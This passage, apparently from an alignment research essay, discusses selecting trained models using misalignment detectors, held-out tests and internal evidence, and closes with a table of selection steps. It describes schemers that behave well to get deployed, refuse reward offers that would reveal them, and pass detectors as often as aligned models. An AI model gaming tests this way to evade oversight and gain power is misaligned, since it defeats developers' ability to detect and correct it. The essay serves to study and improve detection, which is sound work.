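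*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. Some are better reserved for measurement, and others are more useful in training. That seems right, since a signal that raises $p$ is wasted if the developer only measures with it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also allows for training against detectors, and suggests that this is more useful when the detector is more robust. The dispute is about how often training changes the model's goal rather than just the detector's reading. One test would be to train models against one detector and see whether other detectors then miss more of the remaining bad behaviour.

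This arithmetic needs values for $a$ and $m$, which are hard to get. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of misaligned models than if it catches 99%. Researchers can estimate this catch rate by building models that are misaligned on purpose, but those may be easier to catch than models that became misaligned by accident. Labelling examples is also hard. *Misalignment classifiers* notes that the same record of actions can be innocent if the agent failed a test by mistake and deceptive if it failed deliberately.

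### Which misaligned models get through?

A detector can lower the overall chance of choosing a misaligned model while raising the chance of choosing the most dangerous kind. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains this by arguing that a motivation gains influence over a model's behaviour to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the motivation to be selected, first by training and then by developers deciding what to deploy. Several motivations can earn high reward in training. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, while a schemer behaves well to be deployed because it wants something it can get only through deployment, such as long-term power.

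Held-out tests can expose many misaligned motivations. If developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful action, for example, a reward-seeker takes the offer and reveals itself, but a schemer has a reason to refuse. Suppose that a tenth of the misaligned candidates in the worked example are schemers and that they pass the detector as often as aligned models do, 90% of the time. The other misaligned candidates must then pass 23% of the time to give the overall rate of 30%. Selecting the candidates that pass lowers the misaligned share from 50% to 25% but raises the schemer share from 5% to 7.5%, even with independent retries and no training against the detector.

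The essay offers a way to reason about selection but little direct evidence about how often each motivation arises. It notes that schemers may fail to tell a test from a real opportunity, and that habits from pretraining can outweigh selection because training never optimizes fully. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. Still, the argument assumes only that some misaligned models are better than others at passing tests. It also supports including an internal test among the detectors, because a model has less deliberate control over its internal activity than over its behavior.

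### A selection procedure

Nobody appears to have tested the following procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its steps is uneven:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use ID accuracy to drop clearly weaker candidates, and keep all the near-ties | Tested | Correlations across many image models; near-ties that behave differently on new data |
| 2. Make the candidates differ in what they learn, by varying the data and method as well as the seed | Tested on classifiers | DivDis compared with two ordinary networks |
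| 3. Score each suspected proxy separately on its own distinguishing cases, and record what each candidate did | Tested | Sentence pairs, bracket strings, mazes and pretraining checkpoints |
| 4. Run the candidates on unlabelled data from the new distribution, and label cases where they disagree | Tested on classifiers; argued for agents | DivDis |
| 5. Use internal evidence to reject candidates and to suggest new tests, but not to clear a candidate | Partly tested | Small transformers; audits of Claude |
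| 6. Apply a detector that played no part in training or in the earlier steps, with a pass mark fixed in advance | Argued | Bayes' rule; Chen and colleagues used an unseen benchmark in a similar way |
| 7. After a failure, train a new candidate independently and count the failures | Argued | The calculation for independent retries |
| 8. If failures lead to changes in training, replace the detector before testing again | Argued | The effect of a rising $m$ |

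If every candidate fails the third step, the developer should add distinguishing cases with correct labels or rewards to the training data rather than choose the candidate that fails least. The CoinRun researchers did this by moving the coin in a few training levels. The developer then needs new distinguishing cases, of a kind that training didn't include, to find out whether the candidates have learned the goal or only how to handle the cases they were trained on.
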